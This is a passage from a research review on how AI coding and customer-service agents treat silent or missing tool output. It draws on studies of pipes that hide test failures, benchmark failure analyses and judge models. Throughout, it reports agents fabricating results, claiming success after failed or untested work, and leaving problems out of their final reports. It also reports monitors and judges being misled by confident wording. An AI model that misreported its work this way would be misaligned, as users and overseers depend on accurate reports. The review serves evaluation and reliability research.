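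The labels came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model from the same family as the one under test, and models tend to favour output that resembles their own. One person checked 30 of the labels and agreed with the model 94.4% of the time on the questions used in the main analysis. The check was small, but only a very large bias could produce 45.3% in one row and zero in another.

### Empty results that may be correct

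*Guardrails as Scapegoats* (Singh, 2026) seems to contradict the other study's low fabrication rate of 8.1% for empty results. Singh gave four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Llama models) routine requests, such as pulling up a customer's profile, and had the tool return a success status with an empty list, a null value, an unfamiliar error code or a nearly empty record. The models fabricated in 56.6% of the 396 valid trials.

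Much of the difference probably comes from what counts as fabrication. Singh's definition includes reporting "no transactions found" as if that were a verified result. One response that counts as fabrication said that no profile data was available for the ID. Another, which counts as honest, said that the model had been unable to retrieve the profile and that the data might not be available. Many users would read these two replies as nearly the same.

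A working database also returns an empty list when it has no matching record, so the feedback is ambiguous, like a `find` command that prints nothing. Singh knew that the tool had failed, but nothing in the model's feedback indicated this. If the database is complete and the query correct, "no transactions found" is the right answer. The 56.6% is best read as the rate at which models accepted an unusable result without mentioning that the lookup might have failed. A better reply would have mentioned both possibilities, or the agent could have tested the lookup on a record it knew existed.

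Singh's study is in one way closer to the behaviour in question than Sethi and colleagues' study, because the model can naturally read an empty result as a normal outcome. Null values, which make the absence more explicit, produced the most honest answers. The figure leaves out 84 of the original 480 trials, which Singh excluded mostly because the Llama models got stuck calling the tool repeatedly. Each trial also ended after one lookup, so the agent never had to act on its conclusion.

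### Actions that return nothing

In all of these studies, the agent mostly reads a value back from its tool. None isolates an action that fails and produces no output, just as it would if it had succeeded. Such failures do occur outside experiments. *RECEIPT* (2026) uses the term "false return" for a command that ends with status 0 without performing the requested action. This can happen when a program asks for confirmation, gets no reply because no one is at the keyboard, and skips the action. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) replayed recorded commands through several harnesses to check whether they arrived intact. When the coding tool Qwen Code launched commands through `cmd.exe`, the Windows command interpreter, 30 of 31 multi-line commands ran as an empty program. These measurements show that the harness or the program can produce the problem, but not how an agent reads the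 result.

Some newer test environments have most of what an experiment on agents would need. In *AgentFaultBench* (2026), agents create issues and write reports on a real GitLab server. The executor records whether each operation ran, and a fault layer can then change the response before the agent sees it. The scoring separately checks the state of the server and looks for unsupported claims that the work is complete. However, the incident tasks require the agent to verify its work before it answers, so they can't measure how often an agent would check unprompted. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) uses real file operations and a shell tool that returns standard output, standard error and the exit status. Its closest fault to a silent failed action is a "partial success", in which the tool returns a degraded result.

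Agents can also wrongly report success when they do receive feedback. *Incident-Arena* (2026) describes a test in which a hidden process undid the agent's database repair about once a second. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that the problem was fixed after making a test write that succeeded in the brief interval before the fault returned. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes the reverse problem, in which a server carries out an action but the agent receives a timeout. An agent that treats the timeout as a failure and retries may perform the action twice.

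A direct test of how agents interpret silence would use a command that normally prints nothing when it succeeds, such as `cp`, and independently vary whether the copy happens and what the agent sees. Every run should start from the same point in a saved trajectory, and the prompt should not mention checking the result.

| What the agent sees after `cp` | Does the copy happen? | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
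| Nothing | Yes | How often the agent checks after ordinary silence |
| Nothing | No | Whether it finds the problem later, and what it tells the user |
| An error message | No | What it does when it knows about the failure |
| A notice that the output is unavailable | Yes | Whether it treats silence differently from a known lack of information |
| "Your command ran successfully and did not produce any output." | No | Whether the harness's assurance makes it check less |

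In the first two rows the agent receives exactly the same text, so its next command can't depend on whether the copy happened. Its behavior can differ only later, once another command runs into the missing file. A researcher can therefore test whether agents read silence as success by comparing the first row with the fourth, without breaking any tools. If the agent carries on the same way after silence as after a notice that the output is unavailable, it may be following its plan without interpreting the result. If it checks after the notice but not after silence, it is treating silence as evidence. The last row would test the effect of the message SWE-agent sends after commands that produce no output, which its developers never measured.

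Repeating the first row with commands whose silence means different things would also be useful. An agent that weighs silence sensibly should check least often after a silent `mkdir`, more often after a `cp` with `2>/dev/null`, and most often after a silent `make`, since `make` normally prints output. The runs are short, but distinguishing a 20% checking rate from a 30% rate takes about 300 runs per condition by the usual statistical standards, or more if many runs share the same task.

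## Coding agents that hide their own error messages

The experiments so far put the fault in the tool. An agent can also lose the evidence of a failure when every tool works, because of how it wrote the command. Suppose an agent has fixed a bug in a Python project and wants to see only the end of the test output. It runs:

`pytest tests/ifds | tail -5`

`pytest` runs Python tests, and `tail -5` prints the last five lines it receives. The vertical bar, called a pipe, sends the first program's output to the second. If the folder `tests/ifds` doesn't exist, `pytest` runs no tests and returns an error status. `tail` still prints what it received and exits with 0 because the printing succeeded. By default, the shell returns only the last program's status, as *Pipelines* in GNU's Bash manual explains. The harness therefore receives a 0 even though no tests ran.

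### What each shortcut removes

Agents have several ways to shorten or quieten a command, and they remove different evidence:

- `pytest tests/ifds | tail -5` loses the error status but usually keeps the error text. Standard error doesn't pass through an ordinary pipe, so the message bypasses `tail`. If the agent adds `2>&1` before the pipe, the message goes through `tail` as well, which may cut it.
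- `pytest tests/ifds 2>/dev/null` discards the error text but keeps the status.
- `pytest tests/ifds || true` keeps the text but loses the status. If the first command fails, the shell runs `true` and returns its 0 instead.
- `pytest tests/ifds 2>/dev/null | tail -5` loses both the error text and the status.

Even with the last of these, an agent may be able to tell that no tests ran, because `pytest` normally prints a summary on standard output. But `cp` prints no summary, so an agent that runs `cp app.conf /etc/app/ 2>/dev/null || true` gets an empty result and a status of 0 whether or not the copy worked.

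Bash's `pipefail` setting makes a pipeline return the status of the rightmost command that failed, or 0 if they all succeeded. With it on, the first command in the list would return the error status from `pytest`. The setting can't restore text that the agent discarded, and `|| true` still makes the status 0.

### What pytest reports when it runs no tests

`pytest` treats an empty test run as a problem. Its *Exit codes* lists 0 if all tests passed, 1 if some failed, 4 for a usage error and 5 if pytest found no tests. The project's test file, *acceptance_test.py*, checks for 4 when a path doesn't exist, with the message "file or directory not found" on standard error, and for 5 when a folder exists but contains no tests.

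However, another test in the same file makes `pytest` skip the only test it finds, then checks that the exit status is 0. An agent can therefore get an accurate 0 from `pytest`, even without a pipe, after a run in which no test checked anything.

### An outdated test command

Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, studied what agents do when a project's instructions contain a command like this. Many projects have a file, usually `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, that tells coding agents how to test the code and where to find things. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, loads it at the start of each session. The researchers looked for instructions that had been correct until someone moved the code, and that had survived later edits of the file. They chose three:

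- In pyflow, a tool for analysing Python programs, the file says to run `pytest tests/ifds`, but the tests moved to `tests/analysis/ifds` in July 2026.
- In cog, a tool for packaging machine-learning models, it gives the old location of a piece of code.
- In aghub, a project written in Rust, it describes how to add a component, using a folder that has since moved.

The researchers then planted small bugs that each project's own tests could catch, making 22 tasks. Each task had three versions, with the instruction left outdated, corrected, or removed. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each attempted every version five to seven times in Claude Code, for a total of 732 runs. The prompt was only a bug report, which either named the broken function or described just the general area.

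Agents used the outdated path in 78 of 80 runs in pyflow and 55 of 80 in aghub. They never did so in cog, where no task required the code in question. The hidden failures occurred mainly in pyflow, where 64 of the 80 runs with the outdated command included at least one call that ran no tests. Claude Code flagged none of these calls as an error. The wrong folder came from the instruction file, but the agents caused the missing error themselves by piping the documented command into `tail` or `head`.

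In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the uncorrected command, the first check of the fix ran no tests, compared with none of its 40 runs with the corrected command. Haiku also discarded the error text with `2>/dev/null` in 16 of the 38 runs in which it used the old path. By contrast, Claude Code could detect a missing path when it received the command's status, and it flagged an error in 33 of 55 runs in aghub, where agents searched a folder that no longer existed.

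One Sonnet run in pyflow shows how this works. The researchers had reversed a condition in the code, which made one test fail.

1. The agent searched the repository.
2. It read the relevant code.
3. It edited the condition, which fixed the bug.
4. It ran the documented test command, piped through `tail`. The folder was gone, so `pytest` ran no tests, but the shell returned a success status. The output did indicate that no tests had run.
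5. It made a second attempt to test the fix, which still didn't verify it.
6. It made a third attempt, and this one confirmed that the fix worked.

With the corrected instruction, the agent took the same first three steps and needed one test call, making four calls in total instead of six. With the instruction removed, it needed five. The bug was fixed by the third call in every version, so a benchmark based only on the final code would give them all the same score. Mehtiyev and colleagues point out that a measure of good practice that counts any test command as a check would also score them the same.

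### Did the agents believe the success status?

The agents mostly seem not to have mistaken a failed call for a success. The shell and the harness recorded a success, but the model could also read the printed text and usually acted on it. In all 40 of Sonnet's runs with the outdated command, the first call that ran no tests printed that the folder was missing and that no tests had run. All 40 went on to run real tests. Across pyflow and aghub, agents reached the right tests or folder in 130 of the 133 runs in which they had used an outdated path, typically within two calls. In pyflow they fixed the bug in 79 of 80 runs, the same as with the corrected command.

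This is fairly good evidence that these models don't rely on a success status when the output contradicts it. It is weaker evidence about missing feedback, since Sonnet's output was neither empty nor ambiguous. Haiku's 16 runs with discarded errors are closer to that case. The study doesn't report their outcomes separately, but 36 of Haiku's 38 runs eventually ran real tests, so at least 14 of the 16 did.

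But running the right tests later doesn't prove that an agent noticed the first run was empty. An agent that believed its fix had passed might still run the full test suite before finishing, and the study would count that as a recovery. Searching the repository between the two test runs is better evidence, because an agent satisfied with its first result would have had less reason to search. In pyflow, 27 of Haiku's runs and 27 of Sonnet's included such a search.

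The high rate of fixed bugs is weak evidence either way, because the bugs were small. In four of the eight pyflow tasks, Sonnet produced exactly the same patch in all 15 runs. When an agent's first fix is nearly always right, treating an empty test run as a pass does no visible harm. On harder tasks, where the first fix is often wrong, an agent that did this would be more likely to deliver broken code.

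The outdated command added only modest extra work, too. Sonnet made about 7.8 tool calls per run with it and 5.8 with the corrected command, though the difference isn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Sonnet also made 7.8 calls when the researchers removed the command altogether. Haiku's runs varied too much to show a difference.

The agents' final reports to the user are more worrying, because only 21 of 133 mentioned the outdated path. Whether an agent mentioned it seems to depend on when the agent encountered it. When the bug report named the broken function, Sonnet usually didn't run the documented command until it was checking its fix, and it mentioned the missing folder in 17 of 20 runs. When the bug report was vague, Sonnet ran the command earlier, to reproduce the bug, and mentioned the folder in none of 20 runs. Haiku mentioned it in 3 of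 38 runs. In aghub, 1 of 55 final reports from the two models described the problem.

These omissions aren't false successes, because nearly all the agents in pyflow had run real tests by the end and could truthfully say that their fix had passed. The tasks also asked for a bug fix, not better documentation. But no agent edited the instruction file or suggested correcting it, so the next agent to work on the project would run into the same empty test. Even the full trajectory may not reveal the cause, because agents mentioned the instruction file before first using the outdated path in only 2 of the 133 runs.

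The figure of 64 in 80 covers only what happens once a test command is broken, in one repository, with two models from one company, so it doesn't show how often agents encounter broken commands. Mehtiyev and colleagues cite a survey by Treude and Baltes that flagged possibly outdated references to code in the instruction files of 23% of 356 repositories. Many of those references would be harmless, as the one in cog was.

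### Why agents shorten their output

The obvious reason for an agent to hide output is to save space in the model's context. Dex (2025), in *Context-Efficient Backpressure for Coding Agents*, a post on HumanLayer's company blog, says that a test run might print more than 200 lines. If every test passed, that output can use 2% to 3% of the model's context to report a result that would fit in ten tokens. Dex suspects that training has made recent models too cautious about context.

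Shortening a command's output often wastes more than it saves. Dex reports many complaints about agents that pipe a five-minute test suite into `head -n 50`, miss the part they need, and have to run it again. *Using Claude Code, May 2026* (okuvshynov, 2026) describes the same problem with `tail -n 20`, which hides anything interesting early in a long command's output.

A script can save context without hiding failures. Dex's own script stores a command's output in a temporary file and checks the exit status. If the status is 0, the agent sees a check mark and a short description. Otherwise it sees the full output, and the script passes on the original status. The missing folder in pyflow would have shown up as a failure. But because the script relies on the exit status, it would print a check mark after a run in which `pytest` skipped every test or, with `pipefail` off, after a failing command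 that already ended in `| tail`.

Agents may also have learned this habit from people. Language models learn to write shell commands largely from human examples, and people routinely pipe output into `tail` and discard errors. This explanation is plausible, but I know of no experiment that separates it from the effect of limited context.

Human programmers make the same mistake. In *ci*, a proposed change to Bitcoin Core's automated test scripts, maflcko (2026) warned that without `pipefail` "some failures are silently ignored". The software company Atlassian has a support page, *Pipelines builds succeeds even on command failure*, for customers whose builds pass even though a piped command failed. *The test gate that passed a failing build*, rulestack's postmortem on pipes and exit codes, describes a check that approved a commit whose automated tests then failed.

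Turning on `pipefail` can produce false alarms, so leaving it off isn't always careless. In Bitcoin Core's script, maflcko found that one pipeline would fail just because `grep` had no matching line. The default also does little harm at a terminal, where people usually read the text and ignore the exit status. It becomes risky when a program relies on the status, as a harness does when it decides whether to flag an error.

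### How often agents do this

Usage data shows that agents often shorten text, but not how often this hides a failure. On SyFI TraceLab, a website for exploring the recorded sessions that Zhu and colleagues analysed, `head` made up 8.5% of the programs Claude ran through the shell, and `tail` made up 5.1%. At 5.62 programs per call, that is about 76 uses of `head` or `tail` per 100 calls. Subtracting Claude's share from the combined totals gives roughly 6 per 100 calls for Codex, which more often selects lines with `sed`.

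The share of Claude's calls that contain `head` or `tail` must be lower than 76%, because one call can use them several times. Many of these uses are harmless, such as reading the first 50 lines of a file or listing the last few commits.

Other pipes can hide a failed status too. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) tested agents on office tasks and recorded how they wrote their shell commands. When the shell was their only tool, Claude Opus 4.8 used a pipe in 56.4% of its calls on one benchmark and 32.5% on another, and GPT-5.5 did so in 51.8% and 38.0%. These counts include pipes into any program, as well as pipe symbols inside code embedded in a command. Since both models pipe often, Codex's low figure may be due more to its harness or its users' tasks than to the underlying model.

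A better estimate would count only tests and builds, and researchers could start with the published data. For each call, SyFI TraceLab provides a skeleton of the program names and the operators between them, such as `grep | head`. A researcher could use these to count how often agents pipe `pytest` into `tail` or follow it with `|| true`. The skeletons leave out arguments and would probably not show `2>/dev/null`. They also don't show how many test runs failed, so the researcher would still need to rerun the commands without the pipe or find the original output.

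## Failed runs on agent benchmarks

Usage records show which commands agents run, but rarely whether the work succeeded. When an agent stops working on a benchmark task, an automatic check of the environment shows whether it succeeded, so a researcher can trace each failed run back to the mistake behind it. Because nobody planted these failures, they are more realistic than injected faults, but someone has to judge afterwards what went wrong and what the agent could have known.

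Zhao and colleagues, who described the silent change of directory, did this for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. They collected 3,843 runs by seven models in three harnesses and kept 1,794, excluding runs that timed out or were incomplete. Of these, 1,184 had failed. The filter may have removed some relevant cases, because an agent waiting on a command that has hung without output is likely to time out.

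The models date from 2025, and no pairing of model and harness passed more than 45% of its runs. Agents have improved a lot since then. In November 2026, Snorkel AI, a data company that contributes to Terminal-Bench, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 71% on 26 difficult coding tasks, compared with 53% for Fable 5.1. It also reported that mid-run terminal failures had nearly disappeared. Zhao and colleagues' data is therefore more useful for showing how agents fail than for estimating how often current ones do.

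### From the error to the first visible sign

The annotators marked three steps in each failed run. The decisive error, the mistake that set the run on course to fail, came at a median of step 7. Lock-in, the point after which the run did not recover, came at a median of step 12. The first observable failure, when something visibly went wrong, came at a median of step 16. The median run length was 27 steps.

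Agents usually had less time to recover than those medians suggest. In 39% of failed runs, lock-in came at the same step as the decisive error. The median gap between the two was one step, but in 239 runs the agent had more than ten steps to recover.

A typical failing agent thus worked for nine or ten steps before anything looked wrong. This would happen if agents took the absence of an error as success, but also if they misread the task, since a program written to the wrong specification can run without errors. The delay is good evidence that errors are often invisible at first, but weak evidence about how agents interpret missing feedback.

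### The silent change of directory, step by step

In the run with the silent change of directory, the agent had to commit a website to a Git repository. At step 2, it tried to find the repository and move into it with one line:

`REPO_DIR=$(dirname "$(find . -name .git | head -1)"); cd "$REPO_DIR"`

`find` searches the current folder and everything below it for `.git`, where Git keeps a repository's records. `head -1` keeps the first match, `dirname` removes the last part of its path, and `cd` moves to the folder that remains. The agent ran this line from `/app`, and it printed nothing.

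The `cd` probably succeeded without changing the directory, although Zhao and colleagues say that it silently failed. If `find` has no match, `dirname` receives an empty string and prints `.`, and `cd .` succeeds, so checking the exit status would not have helped.

The agent's command passed the output of `find` straight to `dirname`, which hid the useful evidence that `find` had returned nothing. If the agent had run `find` separately, it would have seen that there was no match. That feedback would still have been ambiguous, but it would have been relevant.

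The screen may not have been blank, either. According to Harbor's *Terminus-2*, the documentation for the harness in this run, the model's only tool is an interactive terminal session. The output of such a session normally includes the shell's prompt, which often names the current directory. If it did here, the result of the agent's next command would have started with `/app` again, a sign that the agent hadn't moved.

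The missing output from the later Git commands is harder to explain. At step 6, the agent asked Git for the current branch and created a new one, but Zhao and colleagues' account shows no output. Git normally prints something in response to these commands, whether or not they work.

| Step | Command | Reported output | Usual output inside a repository | Usual output outside one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
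| 6 | `git branch --show-current` | none | the branch name | an error |
| 6 | `git checkout -b main` | none | a message about the new branch | an error |
| 23 | `git add -A` | "not a git repository" error | nothing | an error |

"No output" at step 6 may be the annotators' shorthand, or the published version of the command may leave out a `2>/dev/null`. The harness may have read the screen before Git printed its message, but then the message should have appeared in a later result. The full trajectory, which Zhao and colleagues released with their dataset, should show what happened.

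Whether Git printed an error at step 6 affects what the run is an example of. If Git printed its usual error, the agent ignored a clear warning and built the site anyway, so only the first four steps involve missing feedback. If Git printed nothing, the lack of output was itself a warning, as it is with `make`.

Zhao and colleagues place lock-in at step 6, because the agent never revisited its assumption after that. It wrote every page of the site in `/app` between steps 7 and 22, and the error from `git add` came at step 23. Lock-in here seems to describe only what the agent went on to do, since running `pwd` at step 10 would have revealed the mistake while most of the site was still unwritten.

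They also say that the agent read the empty result as success. But in its published reasoning, the agent never mentions the result, only its plans to find the repository and then set up a branch and start on the site.

### Causes of the failures

The annotators assigned one cause to each decisive error. False premises were the most common, at 30.7%. Output misreading accounted for 4.4%, ignored signals for 4.1% and premature action for 3.7%. Most of the rest came from gaps in the model's knowledge (24.0%) and neglected requirements (14.9%).

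The failure categories don't include one for silence, so these figures give only a rough upper limit on how often agents treated missing feedback as success. The three categories that could most naturally include such cases (false premises, output misreading and premature action) make up 38.8% of the failures, or about 460 runs. Some cases could fall outside these three, because an annotator could have blamed a knowledge gap instead, for instance if the agent didn't know what `dirname` does with an empty string. The true share is probably far lower than 38.8%, since a false premise can be about anything in the task or the environment.

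In Zhao and colleagues' own example of a false premise, the agent made the opposite mistake. A Gemini model had to create the folder `/srv/shared` and set rules for who could use it. It first tried with `sudo`, which runs a command with administrator rights, and the shell replied that `sudo` was not found. It then ran:

`mkdir -p /srv/shared && sudo groupadd research`

The shell again reported that `sudo` was not found. But `&&` runs the second command only if the first one succeeds, so the error from `sudo` meant that `mkdir` had worked. The agent instead concluded that it lacked permission to create the folder and built everything in its home directory. At the end it checked the access rules there and found them all set, but this was the wrong folder. The agent would have done better to treat the lack of an error from `mkdir` as success.

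Comparing the three harnesses is a crude test of whether reporting return codes helps. mini-SWE-agent gives the model a return code after each command, while Terminus-2 returns the text on the screen. If return codes prevented many misjudgements, a smaller share of mini-SWE-agent's failures should come from what Zhao and colleagues call epistemic errors, which include all the causes above except knowledge gaps. Averaged over the seven models, these errors caused 58% of failures in mini-SWE-agent, 54% in OpenHands and 62% in Terminus-2. Most of the gap between mini-SWE-agent and Terminus-2 comes from one model, Claude, at 64% and 80% respectively. Terminus-2 also had the highest average pass rate, at 38% against 30% for mini-SWE-agent. The harnesses differ in many other ways, so return codes may still help, but any benefit was too small to be clear from this comparison.

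### Responding to errors

Failed runs did not contain noticeably fewer error signals than successful ones. Agents received at least one in 72% of failed runs and 74% of successful runs. The difference was in what they did next. In 92% of successful runs the agent responded to at least one signal, compared with 37% of failed runs. (These percentages must refer to runs that had a signal, because 92% is more than 74%.)

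This is some evidence that missing feedback was not the main reason these runs failed. But a run can contain an error message even if the decisive error didn't produce one, and the first visible sign usually came well after that error.

The gap between 92% and 37% also overstates the difference in attentiveness. Zhao and colleagues counted only responses made before recovery became impossible. A successful run never reaches that point, so the agent could respond at any time, while many failing agents had only a few steps to do so. Responding to an error also often turns a run into a success, and 71% of the successful runs included at least one error from which the agent recovered.

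Only 18% of failed runs ended soon after lock-in. In 28%, the agent spent most of its remaining steps on checks that could no longer change the outcome. In another 24%, it mostly repaired the wrong problem.

In 26% of failed runs, the agent fabricated success by backing a claim of results or completion with fake evidence. In 84% of these cases, the fabrication began at or after lock-in, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that it is a response to failure, not a cause. The labelling may partly explain this timing, because an annotator may be inclined to mark a run as lost at the step where the agent starts making up results. Either way, fabrication is a poor measure of how often agents mistake missing feedback for success, because an agent that sincerely made this mistake would not need fake evidence.

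### A monitor that reads along

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a model could catch failures in progress by reading the trajectory up to a given step. It caught 18.2% of failures, or 28.8% when it also had the task's requirements. It wrongly flagged only 2% to 3% of successful runs when it read their early steps.

The monitor was mostly too late, flagging between 3.7% and 8.7% of failures before lock-in, depending on the setup. Even when given the requirements, it caught only 32% of failures caused by a false premise, up from 15% without them.

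This is unsurprising if the monitor gets only the information the agent gets. After the silent change of directory, it would have received the same blank result, with no way to inspect the machine. Giving the monitor the requirements can help, because a requirement that the site be in a repository is a reason to look for evidence that it is. But the monitor would need to run a command to get that evidence.

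### False success in customer service

An agent's final message is easier to study at scale than its beliefs during a run. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 runs by agents from eight model families on tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The benchmark compares the environment's final state with the state the task required, and it marked 1,730 of the runs as failures.

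Advani sorted the failures by the wording of the agent's last message. A failed run counted as a false success if the message contained a phrase such as "successfully" or "has been" and no phrase such as "I cannot" or "transferring you to a human". It counted as an honest failure if the message contained only the second kind of phrase, and as ambiguous otherwise. The labels matched human judgment in 91.5% of the 200 failures checked.

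| Domain | Runs | Failures | False successes among failures | False successes among all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | about 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | about 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | about 0.4% |

Elsewhere in the paper, the retail figure is 48%.

These rates probably overstate false success, because the benchmark fails a run if any part of the final state is wrong. Suppose a customer wants to return two items, and the agent returns one and writes "your return has been processed". That message may be true of the item it returned, but the run would count as a false success. The human check concerned how the agent closed the conversation, so it doesn't rule this out.

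The study also does not show whether missing feedback led to the false claims, because Advani did not record what the tools had returned before them. The agent might have received an empty result, received an error and ignored it, or never called the tool.

False successes made up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model. Both models had the same tools, so what the environment returned can't fully explain the difference, although the two may have failed on different tasks. Advani read Qwen's reasoning and found that the model tended to give reasons why the action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

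### Why telecom was different

In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the system. In telecom, the simulated customer can also act on it and check whether a fix worked, for example by restarting a phone and reporting that there is still no signal. The agent can then learn from the customer that a fix failed before it closes the conversation. If false successes come partly from a lack of contrary feedback, they should be rare in telecom.

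The pass rates fit this explanation. Agents succeeded in 89% of telecom runs, compared with 78% in each of the other domains, as one would expect if agents try again when they learn that an action failed. But telecom tasks also differ in content, and an agent that can't repair a connection may have an obvious next step, which is to hand the customer to a person. Advani treats the difference as an observation, not proof of a cause, because telecom was the only domain of its kind and had only 15 false successes.

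The labelling rule might also understate the rate of false successes in telecom. Its phrases include words such as "refunded", "booked" and "cancelled", which suit an airline or a shop, but a message that "your internet is working again" matches none of them. Such a message would usually be labelled ambiguous, though, and only 18% of telecom failures were. Even if all of those were false successes, the telecom rate would be 21%, less than half the rate in the other domains.

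A cleaner test would run the same telecom tasks twice, once with the customer able to check the fix and once without.

### Coding agents that never made the change

Advani repeated the analysis on AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps such as email, payments and shopping. Some of these agents end by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, so the labels don't depend on how an agent phrases a message. Of 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status, the agent had written "success" in 75.8%.

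That figure leaves out 1,042 runs in which the two agent designs that Advani analysed stopped without writing a status. If all of these are counted as failures, false successes make up about 49% of all failures, close to the airline and retail rates. When these two designs did write "success", they were wrong 1,425 times out of 2,014, or 71%, which matters more to anyone relying on the status. The models were from the GPT-4o generation, so current ones may do much better.

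Advani excluded two other designs, which wrote "success" whenever they finished. Their status, like SWE-agent's message that a command "ran successfully", does not depend on whether the action worked.

The runs labelled as false successes contained many calls that read data and few that changed anything. Honest failures more often contained repeated attempts to make a change. Many agents in the false successes, then, had never made the change, rather than making it and misreading a silent result. False successes were less common in shopping app tasks (65%) than in music app tasks (95%). Advani suggests that failure is harder to hide when a task requires an order or a payment. A simpler possibility is that a rejected payment returns an error, while a search of the wrong playlist does not.

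### Model judges and confident wording

Companies often use a second model to judge whether an agent completed its task. Advani tested five judges on about 200 tau2-bench runs, roughly half of them false successes and the rest real. Advani scored each judge by AUROC, the probability that it rates a random false success as more likely to have failed than a random real success. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge would get 1.

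Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best result, scoring 0.64 when it did not see the agent's final message and 0.58 when it did. The difference could be due to chance in a sample this size, but it fits the idea that the agent's confident final message misleads the judge. GPT-4o did no better than guessing in most conditions.

One condition gave the judge the benchmark's description of the task, including the list of actions the agent should have taken. A careful reader could compare that list with the agent's tool calls, yet Sonnet scored only 0.63. Advani notes that 0.63 is no better than 0.64 and concludes that judges fail to use information rather than lack it. Comparing 0.63 with 0.58 is fairer, because the judge saw the final message in both conditions. By that comparison, the task description helped a little, as the requirements had helped Zhao and colleagues' monitor.

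The judges also rated honest failures as far more likely to have failed than false successes, although both kinds of run had failed and a perfect judge would have rated them the same. This gap is the clearest evidence that the judges relied on what the agent said about its own work.

The AppWorld results are much less informative. The judges scored at most 0.54, but every run in that test had failed, half with the status "success" and half with "fail". A judge that correctly answered "not completed" every time, with equal confidence, would have scored 0.5.

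Advani's alternative is a small classifier trained on the words in labelled runs. It scored about 0.83 on tau2-bench tasks that were not in its training data. A company that reviewed the 10% of runs the classifier ranked as most suspicious would find 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge, but half of the flagged runs would be false alarms. The score fell to about 0.69 when Advani trained the classifier on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse. The classifier seems to learn the typical wording of failures in a particular domain, and like the judges, it has no access to the database.

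### Claims that the agent's own record contradicts

In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter test to newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They asked coding agents to build new agents from a written description, add features to existing agents, or improve an agent's score. They then compared each coding agent's final report with its trajectory, files and feedback. They counted a report against the agent only if those records contradicted it, not just because the work later failed the hidden tests.

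They checked 61 final reports from the building and improving tasks against the record. Forty reports claimed the work was complete, and the record contradicted 9 of them. The other 21 said the work was partly unfinished or had failed, and the record contradicted none. This doesn't necessarily mean that the agents that reported problems checked their work more carefully, because a report that claims less is less likely to be contradicted.

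The count would have been much higher under Advani's standard, which treats a claim of completion combined with a failed outcome as a false success. The new agents averaged 11.2 out of 100 on the hidden tests and 20 of the 50 scored zero, although 23 of the reports on them included a claim of completion. Most of the agents that wrote those reports had probably seen no direct evidence that they were wrong. They had tried their work on two sample cases and assumed it would work on others.

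Six of the nine contradicted reports came from tasks that required a new agent. In four of these, the coding agent said that its code worked or that it had verified the code, but it had never run the final version. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its program produced the required output on both sample cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

Those four cases are the closest in the study to treating missing feedback as success. The agent had feedback only on an earlier version, but reported as if its last edit had broken nothing. That guess may have been reasonable, since a small edit usually doesn't break a program, but the agent's report of a test was false because nobody had tested the last version. Unlike the runs with `pytest` commands that ran no tests, these runs contained no result for the last version that the agent could have misread.

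In the other two, the agent contradicted feedback it had already received. Qwen3.6 said that its web-research agent was complete and validated, and that every citation led to a source. One round earlier, the evaluator had given both sample cases 5 out of 100 and reported that no citations matched.

Some errors in the contradicted reports from the improvement tasks look more like poor bookkeeping. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote that two tasks had stayed at zero in every round, although its own log listed scores of 36 and 22 for one of them. This made its work look worse than it was, but the report also left out four tasks on which the delivered version had done worse.

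For the tasks that added features, Wang and colleagues found that in 13 of the 33 runs that delivered something, the modified agent reported at least one outcome that its logs or the state of the system contradicted. Each delivery ran on six hidden cases, and one contradiction was enough to count, so the rate per case may be much lower. One modified version of the coding agent OpenHands reported that it had applied a change to the workspace exactly once. Its log had an entry marking the operation as completed, but the change had never been applied locally and a file was missing.

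Another delivery, for the agent OpenClaw, made 53 calls through its new feature on one case, and the product rejected them all. No error was visible, and the run passed the benchmark's validity checks.

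## Reports from everyday use

The harness usually returns each command's output correctly in benchmarks, but in everyday use it sometimes breaks. The agent then receives no output from any command, including commands that always print something.

### Terminals that return nothing

*Terminal Command Output Capture Completely Broken*, a thread on Cursor's forum, collects several faults of this kind from versions released in December 2025 and January 2026. One user's terminal worked at first, but mid-session it began returning an empty result for everything, even `echo "hello"`, which only prints a word. On another user's Windows machine, commands sent to the built-in Linux system created no files and returned no output, but their exit status was 0. Even a made-up command, `nonexistent_command`, returned 0.

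A third user was running tests for a Rails web application. Cursor's terminal display marked the tests as failed, but the agent told the user "All tests pass!" If the agent received an empty result, it should have questioned it, because a Rails test run normally ends with a summary. The user didn't post the tool result, so it's unclear whether it was empty or the agent misread something else.

The same user then opened a new session and asked the agent to get the date from the terminal. This time the agent tried a few approaches and reported that commands were running with exit code 0 but their output wasn't appearing. The agent on the Windows machine investigated further. It wrote in a bug report, which the user pasted into the thread, that it had tried to create files, looked for them with a different tool, and run the made-up command to see whether an error would come back. That last test,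 suggested earlier for a harness that may be dropping errors, worked well here.

The different requests may explain the different reactions. An agent can't give the date without seeing some output, so the missing output is obvious, as the missing bank balances were in Sethi and colleagues' experiment. An agent that has just fixed some code already expects the tests to pass, and it can write its report without seeing any output. But this explanation is based on only two sessions from one user.

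The agent that noticed the missing output may still have trusted the exit status too much. According to its logs, Cursor tried to start a shell at `bin/zsh`, without the leading slash. The user worked around the fault by creating a link at that path. The shell had probably failed to start, in which case the agent's commands never ran.

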